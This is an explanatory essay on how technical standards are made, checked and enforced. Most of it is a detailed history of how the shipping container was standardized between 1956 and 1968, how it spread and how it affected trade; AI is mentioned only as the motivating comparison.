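# What the shipping container, information security and web accessibility teach about setting standards for AI

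## What standards are and how they come to bind

A standard is a documented, shared specification or set of requirements for a product, process or organisation. Standards cover the thread of a screw, the fire resistance of a wall and the signals between a phone and a mast. They are voluntary unless something else, such as a contract or a statute, makes them binding, and firms follow many that are not binding. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), a book-length study of standards, ranks them with roads, ports and power grids in importance to a modern economy.

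The shipping container (from 1956), information security (from 1970) and web accessibility (from 1997) offer lessons for artificial intelligence (AI) because they include some standards that firms wanted and others that firms would rather not have paid for, and AI raises problems of both sorts. The comparison is also timely. The World Bank warns that AI is developing faster than governments and standards bodies can write rules, and research programmes on AI governance have been collecting precedents of this kind since 2019.

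### Types of standard

Definitions of a standard differ mainly over whether it requires consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), count a document as a standard only if it rests on consensus and a recognised body has approved it. The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively*, a part of the same 2025 report, rightly drops that condition. Microsoft's older Word file format, .doc, became a standard in the ordinary sense of the word, although a single company developed it without any committee's agreement. Trade lawyers use "standard" only for voluntary documents and call a binding one a "technical regulation".

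An interface standard lets separately made things work together. Railway gauges, light-bulb sockets and the corner fittings of shipping containers are examples. A quality standard sets a minimum level of safety, security or usability, often to benefit people other than the one who pays to meet it. Some products need both. A phone charger, for example, needs an interface standard for the shape of its plug and a quality standard for its resistance to overheating.

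Standards also differ in what their requirements apply to. A design standard prescribes how to build a product, such as how thick the insulation on an electric cable must be. If somebody invents a material that insulates equally well at half the thickness, a cable that uses it will fail the standard despite being just as safe. A performance standard, such as a limit on a car's exhaust emissions, sets the result and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. A management-system standard covers how an organisation identifies and handles risks, not the properties of its products, so a certified firm may still make poor products. The best known, ISO 9001, requires a firm to have procedures for tracking defects and acting on customers' complaints. Certifiers issued 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates in 2023, covering 1,250,243 sites.

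Under a US trade statute, federal agencies should prefer performance criteria to design criteria where appropriate, according to *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's policy on how agencies use standards. Performance criteria work only if somebody can measure the performance. The World Bank points out that where regulators cannot track chimney emissions, it may be more practical to make factories install scrubbers, which an inspector can see.

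### Who gains, and who needs watching

Whether a standard needs enforcement depends largely on who gains from it. Two invented examples illustrate this, with all figures in millions of dollars a year.

Suppose two shipping lines want to carry each other's containers. Line A's cargo suits long boxes and line B's suits short ones.

| | B uses long boxes | B uses short boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses long boxes** | A earns 10, B earns 6 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |
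| **A uses short boxes** | A earns 1, B earns 1 | A earns 6, B earns 10 |

If each shipping line sticks to its favourite length, each earns 3. Both do better if they agree on either length, but the line that gets its preferred length earns 10 and the other only 6, so each has a reason to fight for its own, as real shipping lines did for years. Now suppose they settle on long boxes. Line B would drop from 6 to 3 if it alone went back to short boxes, and Line A would drop from 10 to 1 if it alone switched. Neither has a reason to cheat, so nobody has to inspect them.

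This depends on the 3 in the top right corner. If line B could earn 7 with short boxes on its own routes, it would ignore the agreement. So interface standards enforce themselves only when companies gain more from following the standard than from using their own designs. Phone chargers may be a case where they didn't. According to the World Bank's *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket*, the European Union first encouraged manufacturers to agree on a common connector, but the effort stalled. A 2022 law then required USB-C on phones, tablets and cameras by 2024 and on laptops by 2026. Apple, which was presumably doing well enough with its own Lightning connector, switched.

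The second example has a different structure. A maker of electric heaters can spend 4 on safer wiring. If it does, fewer faulty heaters come back, which saves the firm 1, and buyers and their neighbours avoid fire damage worth 9.

| | Firm | Everyone else | Total | Firm, facing a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meets the standard** | −3 | +9 | +6 | −3 |
| **Ignores the standard** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

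Society gains 6 from the safer wiring but the firm loses 3, so the firm leaves the wiring alone. An agreement with its competitors will not help, because each faces the same costs and benefits and can undercut the others by quietly skipping the work. The last column adds an inspector who catches one offender in five and a fine of 20. The expected penalty is then 4, which is more than the 3 the firm loses by complying, so it complies. If the inspector catches only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the firm goes back to ignoring the standard. The fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 3, so a severe penalty achieves little when nobody checks.

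A trusted label can sometimes solve the problem without a law. Suppose that 5 of the 9 goes to buyers and 4 to neighbours. Buyers who could tell a safe heater from a dangerous one would pay up to 5 more for the safe one, which could turn the firm's loss of 3 into a gain of 2. They cannot see the wiring, but they could rely on a label from somebody they trust. The label would not make the neighbours pay for their share, so it would not be enough if most of the benefit went to them.

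This fits the broad pattern the World Bank describes, in which standards against harm to third parties are mostly mandatory, while those that solve coordination problems may be mandatory or voluntary. It also fits the history. The World Bank's *The Measure of Progress* (2025) finds that quality standards have often met resistance until the harm became politically damaging. In the nineteenth century, the demand for steam boiler safety standards came from the workers most likely to die in an explosion.

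### Who writes them, and what consensus means

ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which send experts to the drafting committees. In fast-moving industries, firms often prefer a private consortium, such as the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages. Government agencies write standards for their own use. Sometimes a single firm's format becomes dominant. Adobe developed PDF on its own, and ISO later adopted it as a formal standard.

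Firms join committees to steer a market towards their own technology or to get ahead of regulation. When a standard would help everybody a little, each firm may leave the drafting to the others. Participation is also uneven between countries. According to the World Bank, high-income countries send 30 to 60 times as many delegates to ISO's technical committees as low- and lower-middle-income countries do.

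ISO/IEC (2026), in their joint rules of procedure, define consensus as general agreement, which need not be unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it. If that fails, the work can continue, and the objectors can appeal.

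ISO also requires votes. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the work. A committee draft is then circulated for comment, usually for eight weeks. After that, every national body has 12 weeks to vote on the next draft, which passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members and 20 other countries vote, the draft needs 20 of the 30 in favour and fails if 13 or more of the 50 vote against.

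Critics of formal standards bodies usually complain that they are slow. Wide participation may add little to the delay, at least within ISO. The World Bank analyzed ISO's records and found that each additional participating country added only three days to the time it took to publish a standard.

### Checking that a product conforms

Conformity assessment means checking whether a standard has been met, through testing, inspection, audit or certification.

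The cheapest form of checking is self-declaration, in which the maker tests the heater in its own laboratory and states that it conforms. A large buyer, such as a chain of shops, may repeat the check before placing an order. In independent testing, an outside laboratory runs the heater and measures what happens. Certification goes further, with an independent body examining the evidence, perhaps visiting the factory, and giving written assurance that the heater meets the standard. To give people reason to trust the laboratory or the certifier, a higher body can approve it. This is accreditation, which the World Bank's *Reaching the Full Potential of Standards with Quality Infrastructure* calls "checking those who check". Laboratories are checked against a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17025. Where a standard has legal force, public authorities may also take heaters from the shops and examine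 them, which is called market surveillance.

Each layer adds confidence but also costs money. Small makers of surgical instruments in Pakistan, with annual sales of €20,000 to €300,000, told World Bank staff that complying with the EU's rules on medical devices could cost up to €200,000 in the first year and €30,000 in each later year. Such costs include fees for audits and tests, which the firm being examined commonly pays to the examiner. This creates a conflict of interest that accreditation exists partly to control.

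### Routes to binding force

Market pressure is the mildest form of compulsion. A manufacturer may make light bulbs with any base, but it will sell very few that do not fit the sockets in people's homes.

A contract binds more firmly, because once a buyer writes a standard into its terms, a supplier that falls short is in breach, whatever the standard's official status. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) quotes BS 0, the British standard about standards, on how third parties can make a voluntary standard "a commercial necessity". International clothing brands routinely do this to garment factories.

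Governments can do the same with their own purchases, on a scale that few private buyers match. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119, Revised* directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards rather than government-made ones in purchasing and regulation, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Firms that never sell to the government can ignore a purchasing rule, but those that do may find it easier to build everything to the same specification.

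Under negligence law, someone injured by a product can sue its maker for failing to take reasonable care. The court must then decide what reasonable care would have been, and a recognised standard is a convenient measure. Meeting the standard gives a firm a good defence, though not always a sufficient one, and a firm that ignored it will have to justify that choice. The threat of lawsuits also affects firms through their insurance, because large payouts raise premiums. All of this depends on working courts and on victims being able to trace the harm to its source.

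A standard binds most strongly when legislation refers to it. A regulation may name a standard and require compliance with it. European product law instead sets out only broad "essential requirements", for instance that an appliance must not disturb other electrical equipment, and leaves the technical detail to a harmonised standard, which the European Commission has requested from a European standards body. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The firm may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method meets the essential requirements. Britain's wiring rules, BS 7671, have a similar standing. An electrician can in principle satisfy the law in some other way, but following BS 7671 is the most widely accepted way.

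A law that refers to a standard can put part of its own content behind a paywall, because standards bodies sell copies of their standards. National bodies in high-income countries earn on average 38 per cent of their income this way. When the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) consulted on its policy, some respondents wanted every standard that federal rules incorporate to be free online. OMB left the legal question to the Office of the Federal Register and encouraged agencies to consider whether a publisher offers read-only access.

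### Lock-in and the timing problem

Lock-in occurs when a technology or standard persists because switching costs too much, even when a better one exists. Suppose both shipping lines use short boxes, so that A earns 6 and B earns 10, and somebody designs a new box that would earn each of them 12 if both adopted it. A line that switched alone could no longer exchange boxes and would earn 3 at best, so each waits for the other. Now suppose they meet to plan a joint switch, but replacing their old boxes and cranes would cost each of them 3 a year. A would go from 6 to 9, but B would drop from 10 to 9, so B refuses even though together they would be better off by 2. A could negotiate compensation for B, but reaching such an agreement among several hundred lines would be nearly hopeless.

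A standard's installed base is the equipment and habits that people have already built around it. India's change to metric units shows how much work it can take to replace one. The government adopted the system in 1956 and made it compulsory by 1962, and the railways alone had to revise more than 35,000 standard drawings. France, where the metric system began, wrote it into law in 1795, allowed the old units back under Napoleon in 1812, and did not make metric compulsory again until 1840.

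Standards are therefore hard to time. A standard set early may fix the wrong thing, because nobody yet knows what the technology will need. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout was meant to stop a typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Modern keyboards have no such arms but still use the layout, though others may be more efficient. Waiting lets rival designs compete, as Blu-ray and HD DVD did until buyers had largely chosen between them. But once many people have bought the technology, standard-setters can do little except ratify the winning design or ask a great many people to scrap what they own.

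ISO and IEC have rules against standardizing too early or too late. A committee can study an immature technology as a preliminary item with no target date, but the item lapses if it does not become a formal proposal within 24 months. A committee must also cancel or convert any project likely to finish after the market has adopted something else.

The timing problem is somewhat different for quality standards. Heater makers do not need to change their wiring on the same day, so a flawed requirement is easier to correct than a flawed container length. But delay causes injuries as well as inefficiency, and the World Bank notes that standards have sometimes arrived only after serious harm. A performance standard makes timing a little less difficult, since a limit on how hot a heater's casing may get can remain suitable through several generations of heaters.

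## Agreeing on one container, 1956–1968

Before containers, manufactured goods crossed the sea as loose cargo. Dockworkers hoisted crates, sacks and barrels aboard in small lots and packed them into the hold by hand so that nothing would shift on the voyage. The historian Brian Cudahy recounts in TR News (2006) that a ship typically spent as much time in port as at sea. One steamship executive estimated that moving cargo 1,000 feet from the street into the hold cost his company more than carrying it thousands of miles by sea. Because sailing dates were uncertain, exporters often delivered their goods days or weeks early, which gave thieves plenty of time to steal them.

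Malcom McLean, the owner of a trucking firm in North Carolina, traced his interest in cargo handling to 1937, when he spent days at a pier in New York harbour while longshoremen slowly loaded a ship. He first thought of lifting whole trucks aboard, but trailers on wheels waste space and do not stack, so he decided to carry only the trailer bodies and leave the chassis ashore. He bought a small shipping line, Pan-Atlantic, in 1955. On 26 April 1956 one of its converted oil tankers, the *Ideal X*, left Newark for Houston with 58 aluminium truck bodies on its deck, according to *The Box*, Levinson's (2017) history of the container. In Houston, trucks collected the boxes and drove them to customers without longshoremen having handled the contents.

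The following year Pan-Atlantic, which McLean renamed Sea-Land in 1960, rebuilt an ordinary cargo ship so that containers could be stacked in racks below deck. The ship was shorter than the *Ideal X* but could hold 226 containers.

### A different box for every company

McLean's first boxes were 33 feet long because the free space on his tankers divided evenly by 33. In 1957 he moved to 35 feet, the longest trailer length then legal in every state. Matson Navigation, which carried cargo between California and Hawaii, started its container service in 1958 with 24-foot boxes, the length its engineers considered best for Hawaii's narrow roads. The US Army already had the Conex, a much smaller steel box that held about 9,000 pounds, according to The Maritime Executive's *Early Container Equipment*. A small box presumably suited an army that had to land supplies at poorly equipped ports.

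Some companies also saw an advantage in being incompatible. In an essay for the Australian National Maritime Museum, Levinson gives the example of the New York Central Railroad, which used its own containers so that customers could not send freight by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad. Container designs also varied. Some had slots underneath for forklifts, others had eyes on top for lifting hooks, and some would collapse at the bottom of a stack.

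Egyedi's *The Standardized Container* describes the container as a gateway technology, a term the economists David and Bunn used for a device or convention that lets separate production systems work together. They based the idea largely on the rotary converter, which joined electricity networks running on alternating and direct current. Sea-Land's box was already what Egyedi calls a dedicated gateway, because it connected Sea-Land's trucks only to Sea-Land's ships. A generic gateway connects any truck to any ship, and the owners of the trucks and ships need a standard to make that possible.

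Besides matching hardware, a shared container has to be legal on each country's roads, and railways, hauliers and shipping lines must all find it worth carrying even though they face different costs. For example, walls thick enough for a ship in a storm add weight that a truck doesn't need.

### From six lengths to four

The US government pushed early for a common size. In 1958 the Maritime Administration, the agency that subsidised American merchant shipping, set up expert committees on the dimensions and construction of containers. It had leverage over the industry because only ships that could carry standard containers would qualify for its subsidies and mortgage insurance.

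In the same year a private body, the American Standards Association, began parallel work in a committee called MH-5 (for "materials handling"). The idea came from Herbert Hall, a retired engineer from the aluminium producer Alcoa, and Fred Muller, who became the chief American delegate to the international talks. They approached Vince Grey, a marine engineer on the association's staff who later chaired the international committee. Grey recalled in *Friendship Among Equals*, ISO's collection of memoirs, that MH-5 had 75 trade associations and technical societies as members.

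Agreeing on width was fairly easy because American road rules allowed eight feet, and by 1959 MH-5 had also settled on a height of eight feet. Length was much harder, and three groups made competing proposals.

| Proposed by | Lengths (feet) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime Administration | 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 | A compromise between east-coast and west-coast companies |
| MH-5 subcommittee | 12, 17, 20, 24, 35, 40 | Existing sizes, each with a partner of about half the length |
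| National Defense Transportation Association | Multiples of 10 | Easy to combine with the army's Conex boxes |

Egyedi traces each of the three pairs of lengths on the subcommittee's list to a particular constraint. West-coast operators such as Matson wanted 12 and 24 feet. The limit on road trailers explained 17 and 35 feet, while 20 and 40 feet came from the railways, whose closed wagons could be at most 40 feet long. In 1959 several states began to allow 40-foot road vehicles, which removed the main argument for 35 feet. MH-5's chairman then sided with the National Defense Transportation Association, which represented firms that carried military cargo. The 24-foot and 35-foot sizes were dropped after three meetings late in 1959, and in 1961 MH-5 settled on 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet.

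These four lengths are attractive because they combine. A 40-foot space on a ship or railway wagon holds one 40-foot box, two 20s, four 10s, or a 30 and a 10, so a shipping line can build for 40 feet and accept boxes of any of the four lengths. Muller (1967) explained in *The Impact of Container Standards on Integrated Transportation* that the true lengths are slightly shorter than the nominal ones so that a group of small boxes still fits within the 40 feet. A 35-foot box in the same space wastes five feet, and a 24-foot box leaves 16 feet, which is too short for a 20-foot box. A standard with all six of the subcommittee's lengths would have offended fewer companies, but ships and wagons would have had to handle many more awkward combinations.

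### Taking the American sizes abroad

American delegates proposed a similar programme to ISO in September 1960, and ISO's Technical Committee 104 (TC 104) held its first meeting in New York in 1961. The British delegation was so good at parliamentary procedure that it won the secretariats of three of the four subcommittees. It had to give two back before the meeting ended because the British standards body could not take on that much work.

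The Americans proposed the MH-5 sizes to TC 104, and the Europeans proposed a smaller container that their national railways already used under the rules of the International Union of Railways (UIC). In 1961 the committee asked what size of vehicle each country permitted on its roads. American limits were stricter than European ones, so a box that was legal in the United States would be legal in Europe too. In 1962 the committee accepted the American lengths of 10, 20 and 40 feet, and in 1963 it added 30 feet and two very short lengths that it later dropped.

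The width caused a longer argument. Eight feet is 2,438 mm, but most of Europe allowed vehicles 2,500 mm wide, and in 1963 the Dutch delegation proposed using the extra 62 mm. The Scandinavian countries, Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Spain agreed. The United States, Britain, the Commonwealth countries and Japan opposed this, mainly because of their road rules. Britain and Japan also feared that conceding 2,500 mm would lead to a demand for 2,600 mm. The opponents offered to accept the wider box, but only if it was no longer than 30 feet.

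The Europeans gave up the 2,500 mm width to keep the 40-foot length, which they thought indispensable for the expected growth in cargo. On floor space alone this was the better choice, since a box 40 feet long and 2,438 mm wide covers 29.7 square metres, measured on the outside, against 22.9 for one 30 feet long and 2,500 mm wide. The Europeans also hoped that containers would become cheap enough to make up for the lost width.

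The delegates may have underestimated how much a few centimetres of width would matter later. In 1963 loaders filled containers by hand, and most people in the trade thought pallets inside a container wasted space. The Scandinavian delegates asked for a container that suited the common 800 by 1,200 mm pallet, but without success. Two such pallets side by side need 2,400 mm plus some slack, and a container that measures 2,438 mm across the outside is too narrow inside to fit them.

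The Americans compromised on height. Maitland Pennington, an official of the Maritime Administration, told a conference of trailer manufacturers that his government considered 8 feet 6 inches the most economical height for domestic use, but the Europeans had told him bluntly that they would not rebuild their railways to suit American needs (Darker, 1968, *Containerization the unfinished battle for agreed standards*). An American trucking executive at the conference thought it would be cheaper in the long run for the United States to pay for altering the tunnels.

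In April 1963, despite American opposition, TC 104 agreed to include the European railways' own containers as Series 2, alongside the American sizes in Series 1. In the late 1960s it began work on a Series 3 for the small containers of the Soviet Union. Grey thought this tactfully avoided a fight by letting users judge the merits of each series for themselves, and users bought Series 1 containers.

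Egyedi's explanation is that the other two series suited transport within a continent, while the great savings lay in trade between continents, and the United States was Europe's most important trading partner. The committee also worried that developing countries would invest in equipment for Series 3 and neglect Series 1. Grey remembered all three series as part of the first published standard, but Egyedi, who used the archive of the Swedish container committee, found that Series 2 became only a technical report. Egyedi's account is probably more reliable, since Grey was speaking some thirty years later and may have been thinking of the 1967 draft, which contained all three.

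ISO published the Series 1 dimensions in February 1968 as ISO/R 668. The R stood for "recommendation", which is what ISO then called its standards.

### The corner fitting and its patent

A common length is of little use if a crane in the next port cannot pick up the container. Each of a container's eight corners has a hollow steel block, called a corner fitting, with holes in its outer faces. A twistlock is a pin whose oblong head slips through an oblong hole in the fitting, then makes a quarter turn so that it lies across the opening and cannot come out. A crane lowers a frame with four twistlocks onto the top of the container, turns them and lifts, so nobody has to climb up to attach hooks. In much the same way, steel "cones" lock the bottom corners to the container below or to a truck's chassis, as USC Dornsife's *The Box* (2020) describes.

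Keith Tantlinger designed this system in 1955 while working with McLean, and Sea-Land held the patent. The National Castings Company had a rival fitting, in which a wedge forced several lugs apart once they were inside the block. MH-5 rejected that design because it was unproven in general use and cost too much. Sea-Land's fitting had been proven at sea, but other firms needed Sea-Land's permission to make it. If it had become the standard, every other shipping line would have had to build its fleet around a part that a competitor could withhold or price as it liked. Sea-Land had threatened to sue firms that copied its locking system. MH-5 would not adopt a patented fitting as a national standard, and TC 104 also avoided such designs.

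By then Tantlinger was working for the trailer manufacturer Fruehauf and chairing the MH-5 task force on lifting and securing containers, whose proceedings he later called a dog fight. He asked his former employer to release the patent. The company did so in a letter dated 29 January 1963, and also allowed changes to the dimensions of the fitting and the twistlock. This was remarkable because MH-5 had already rejected the company's 35-foot box. McLean may have thought he would gain more from a larger market for container shipping than from licence fees. Another firm, Strick, gave up a twistlock patent in 1966. Egyedi notes that companies seldom give up patents when others are writing a standard.

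The letter removed the legal obstacle, but agreeing on the fitting took another four years. MH-5 rejected a modified version of Sea-Land's design, so the Americans had no national standard to present at the ISO meeting in Hamburg in 1964. Tantlinger described the proposal there anyway and handed out half-scale models. At The Hague in 1965, the delegates were waiting for test results from Detroit, where a container with the American fitting failed under the loads that TC 104 had specified.

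The disagreement was partly about railways. American engineers assumed that cushioned couplings would limit the shock of shunting to 1.5 g, or one and a half times the force of gravity. Wagons in many other countries lacked this cushioning, so the international committee assumed 2 g and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.25, which gives 2.5 g. It also wanted fittings strong enough to withstand lashing on an open deck and to hold when a crane lifted a 40-foot container weighing 30 long tons by its bottom corners, with the lifting force at a 30-degree angle.

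An ad hoc group that included executive vice-presidents of major companies designed a stronger fitting, and buyers soon began to ask for "the ad hoc committee corner fitting" by name. In February 1967 the American association withdrew its own 1965 container standard because of the weak corners and some typographical errors. *Impact of Containerization on Ocean Transportation* (Germane, 1967) reported that American engineers were still looking for a way to strengthen the fitting without altering much of the equipment they had already built to match it.

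TC 104 agreed on the last part of the container standard at its Moscow meeting in 1967. Grey told ISO that until then a company could not ask a manufacturer for an ISO container. Buyers had been afraid of spending a lot of money on the wrong containers, and they placed many orders after the meeting.

### What the standard left open

American manufacturers favoured aluminium and European ones favoured steel. TC 104 ended that argument early by deciding not to specify materials in its standard. The committee wanted only to make containers interchangeable, and a crane lifts either kind in the same way. For strength, it wrote a performance standard, which set only the loads a container had to bear. The decision is more creditable because one of the two men who started the American project came from an aluminium company.

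The loads came from the harshest conditions a container would meet on any form of transport. For vertical loads, this meant the bottom of a stack of six in a ship's hold. If all six are 40-foot boxes weighing 30 long tons each, the upper five weigh 150 tons. Muller's figures include an extra vertical acceleration of 0.8 g for the ship's heaving and pitching, which adds 120 tons. The bottom box must therefore support 270 tons, or 67.5 tons at each corner, not counting the effect of a 30-degree roll. Manufacturers could use any material that could withstand these loads.

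Germane, a professor of logistics at Stanford, gave an example of the benefit of this freedom. Plastic-coated plywood was becoming popular for container walls in 1967 because it was cheap and strong, did not corrode and was easy to repair. A standard that prescribed the wall material would have considerably delayed the plywood's adoption.

Although the container standard was partly a performance standard, it fixed the outside dimensions and the position of the corner holes exactly, because a twistlock will not enter a hole that is two inches out of place, however strong the box is. To decide what to fix, Germane suggested asking whether the system could work without a requirement, and leaving the requirement out if the answer was doubtful. He applied this test to length too, and saw no reason why a container that would only ever travel on one overseas service should not be 35 feet long.

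### The pioneers go to Congress

Sea-Land ran services of that kind. Together with Matson it handled 70 per cent of US container transport in 1965, by Egyedi's figures, and neither company accepted MH-5's sizes. In July 1967 boxes of 24 and 35 feet still made up over 55 per cent of the total, according to consultants who supported the two companies. Sea-Land's executives told a House subcommittee that switching from 35-foot to 40-foot boxes would cut their profit margin on the Puerto Rico route from 10.7 to 4.2 per cent. They had an interest in a gloomy forecast, but a fall in the margin is believable because the company had built its ships around the 35-foot box.

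The two companies feared that the government would force them to adopt the standard. It was voluntary, but the Maritime Administration was offering subsidies to builders of ships designed for the standard boxes, and federal agencies could have asked for standard sizes whenever they shipped government cargo. McLean argued that standards should come from the market. Congress held hearings on container standardization in July 1967 and on cargo container dimensions that autumn.

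The two companies won when Public Law 90-268, approved on 16 March 1968, forbade the government to prefer one carrier over another because of the length, height or width of its containers. Contracts for carrying government property could no longer require a particular size either, unless the Secretary of Defense determined that it was militarily necessary. The rule against preference was still part of the U.S. Code, under *Studies on cargo carriage and cargo containers*, in March 2026. Within about a month of the publication of ISO/R 668, the United States had thus barred its own maritime agency from favouring the dimensions it had proposed for the standard. Sea-Land did not have to change sizes quickly, and the large ships it received in 1972 still had space for 896 of its 35-foot containers.

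### McLean, the committees and the government

McLean showed that containers could be profitable, and the release of his company's patent on a fitting mattered a great deal, but committees set the standard. They chose neither of the lengths he had used, and they strengthened the patented fitting. Levinson told Flexport that McLean took no part in the negotiations over the standard. Even so, people often credit it to a single entrepreneur. *Thinking About Standards Inside of the Box* (Consortium Standards Bulletin, 2006) describes one man launching a de facto standard that spread worldwide "without any governmental action", and the World Bank credits McLean with having standardized the steel box.

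The claim about governmental action is even weaker. McLean bought wartime tankers through a subsidised government programme. The Jones Act of 1920 reserved trade between American ports for American ships, so no foreign line could undercut Sea-Land between Newark and Houston or Matson on routes to Hawaii. The Maritime Administration called for a standard before any shipping line did, and tied funding to it. Levinson describes the US Navy as urging the committees on, because containers of a single size would be more useful in a war. An association of military carriers proposed the lengths in multiples of ten feet that were eventually adopted. The container's width came from road regulations.

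Public money and military interest gave companies strong reasons to seek an agreement, but the government did not design the container. Engineers whose employers wanted different things worked out the details. A private committee's set of lengths prevailed over the Maritime Administration's, which used multiples of eight, and Congress eventually ordered federal agencies to stay neutral.

Orszag argues in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization* that the Vietnam War solved the lack of standardization, because the armed forces preferred the 20-foot container and awarded Sea-Land a large contract in 1967. The war did bring container shipping a great deal of business, but Sea-Land was best known for its 35-foot containers, and TC 104 had accepted the 20-foot length five years before the contract.

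## How the standard container spread and became hard to change, since 1966

The first transatlantic container services opened in 1966, linking the United States with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, before ISO's container committee, TC 104, had finished its standard. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) reports that 122 of 157 countries had a container port or a railway container terminal by 1983. The other 35 still had neither in 1990.

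Some countries adopted containers very quickly. In Britain, the share of suitable trade that travelled in containers rose from 20 per cent in 1967 to about 80 per cent in 1973. Japan's share rose from 20 per cent in 1970 to over 80 per cent by the late 1970s. Both were major adopters, and adoption was generally slower. Rua (2012), in *Fixed Costs, Network Effects, and the International Diffusion of Containerization*, found that container ports spread along an S-shaped curve, with a rapid middle phase, while trade in containers grew more slowly and steadily. After a government decides to build a terminal, thousands of exporters still have to decide to use it.

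### Ships, cranes, ports and wagons

Container capacity is measured in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), so a 40-foot box counts as two. The first converted cargo ships held about 500 TEU, according to Egyedi. Purpose-built ships held about 1,500, and from 1972 the largest held about 3,000. Ports strengthened their piers to support the new cranes and paved large areas for storage. *All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) found that the port of Seattle quadrupled in area between 1961 and 1973. European railways designed a 60-foot wagon that could carry three 20-foot boxes, two 30-foot boxes, or one 20-foot and one 40-foot box. Landlocked Austria and Switzerland could then send containers by rail to Rotterdam and Hamburg.

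Shipping lines paid for much of the early equipment because ports such as New York and London were reluctant to spend heavily on a technology with uncertain returns. Some lines set up at small ports and installed their own cranes. Once the container's success was clear, ports competed to build terminals, and several famous ones lost trade to rivals. Felixstowe and Tilbury took trade from Liverpool and London. Oakland took business from San Francisco, across the bay, whose finger piers had no room for rows of containers.

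The consultancy McKinsey compared British and European shipping before and after the change, in figures that Bernhofen and colleagues collected.

| | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled by dock labour, tons per hour | 1.7 | 30 |
| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance on Australia–Europe imports, per ton | £0.24 | £0.04 |
| Transit time between Europe and Australia, days | 70 | 34 |

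A shared standard made these investments less risky, since a port could buy a crane without knowing whose containers it would lift. It also allowed leasing companies to expand, because they could rent the same container to one shipping line after another as long as it fit each line's ships.

By 1990 the world's fleet of dry cargo containers was 5.1 million TEU, and only 1.6 per cent of it did not meet ISO's standards for height and length. In 1993, 95 per cent had the standard width. Companies followed the standard even though it was voluntary, as one would expect with an interface standard that had reached most of the world's ports.

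### Buying the dockers' consent

Dockworkers had much less to gain. According to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, a text from the Oakland Museum of California, containers cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Dockworkers could not stop the technology for ever, but they could strike, which left expensive ships idle.

On the US West Coast, union rules limited the size of loads and set the number of men in a gang. Some also required longshoremen to handle the same cargo more than once. In October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union gave up many of these restrictions in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could now use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need, though they could not impose an onerous workload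 on any individual.

In return, the employers paid $29 million into a fund, with $1.5 million at the start and another $5 million a year for five and a half years. The fund guaranteed longshoremen and clerks a certain number of paid hours a week if the new methods left them short of work. The guarantee covered only men already registered and did not apply when trade was slow. The fund also paid for other benefits, including early retirement. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day.

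FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that the deal saved shippers and the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. If that is right, the savings were nearly seven times the cost of the fund. The union's leaders had concluded that they could not hold out indefinitely, so they made the deal while they could still get something in return for their consent.

Containers eliminated thousands of union jobs, but the longshoremen who kept theirs did well. By 2002, annual pay on the West Coast docks ranged from about $80,000 to more than $150,000, according to employers' figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. The employers were bargaining with the union at the time and had reason to emphasize how well its members were paid. The people who lost most were probably those who would have become longshoremen in later years, and they were not represented in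 the 1960 negotiations.

### A safety treaty

A container of the right length can still collapse under a stack or fall off a ship. Ships lost dozens of containers overboard around 1969 and 1970. The United Nations agency for shipping, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), had begun to study container safety in 1967. The agency and the UN's Economic Commission for Europe drafted a treaty, which a conference adopted in December 1972.

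IMO's *International Convention for Safe Containers (CSC)*, in force since September 1977, requires a government or a body acting for it to approve containers used in international transport. Approval depends on strength tests that reflect conditions at sea and on land. The manufacturer then fixes a safety plate to the container, and the other countries in the treaty should accept the plate without repeating the checks. The owner must have the container examined periodically.

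ISO's dimensions remained voluntary, while the treaty made safety a legal duty. A weak container at the bottom of a stack endangers dockers and sailors, who did not choose it.

Governments also had a commercial reason to sign the treaty. Without it, each country might have written its own safety rules, and a container could have needed a new inspection at every border. The industry therefore benefited in return for the cost of testing, which is unusual for a quality standard. It also helped that most containers already had the same corner fittings, which the treaty could use to define which containers it covered.

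### Effects on trade

In the first edition of his history of the container, Levinson wrote that the container's importance to the world economy was impossible to quantify. In response, Bernhofen and colleagues tried to measure it. They collected trade figures for 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, broken down into about 500 products, and found the year in which each country first used a container port or railway terminal. They counted a pair of countries as containerised once both had started. Britain started in 1966 and Japan in 1969, for example, so trade between them counted from 1969.

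The economists then asked whether trade grew faster in country pairs with containers than in those without. They allowed for trade agreements, worldwide changes in demand for each product, and anything that affected all of a country's trade in a given period, such as a recession. In a second comparison, they looked only at differences between goods that fitted into containers and goods that did not, using a classification that German engineers had made in 1968.

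| Estimated extra trade | 22 rich countries | All 157 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with containers compared with pairs without, after 15 years | 1,240% | 900% |
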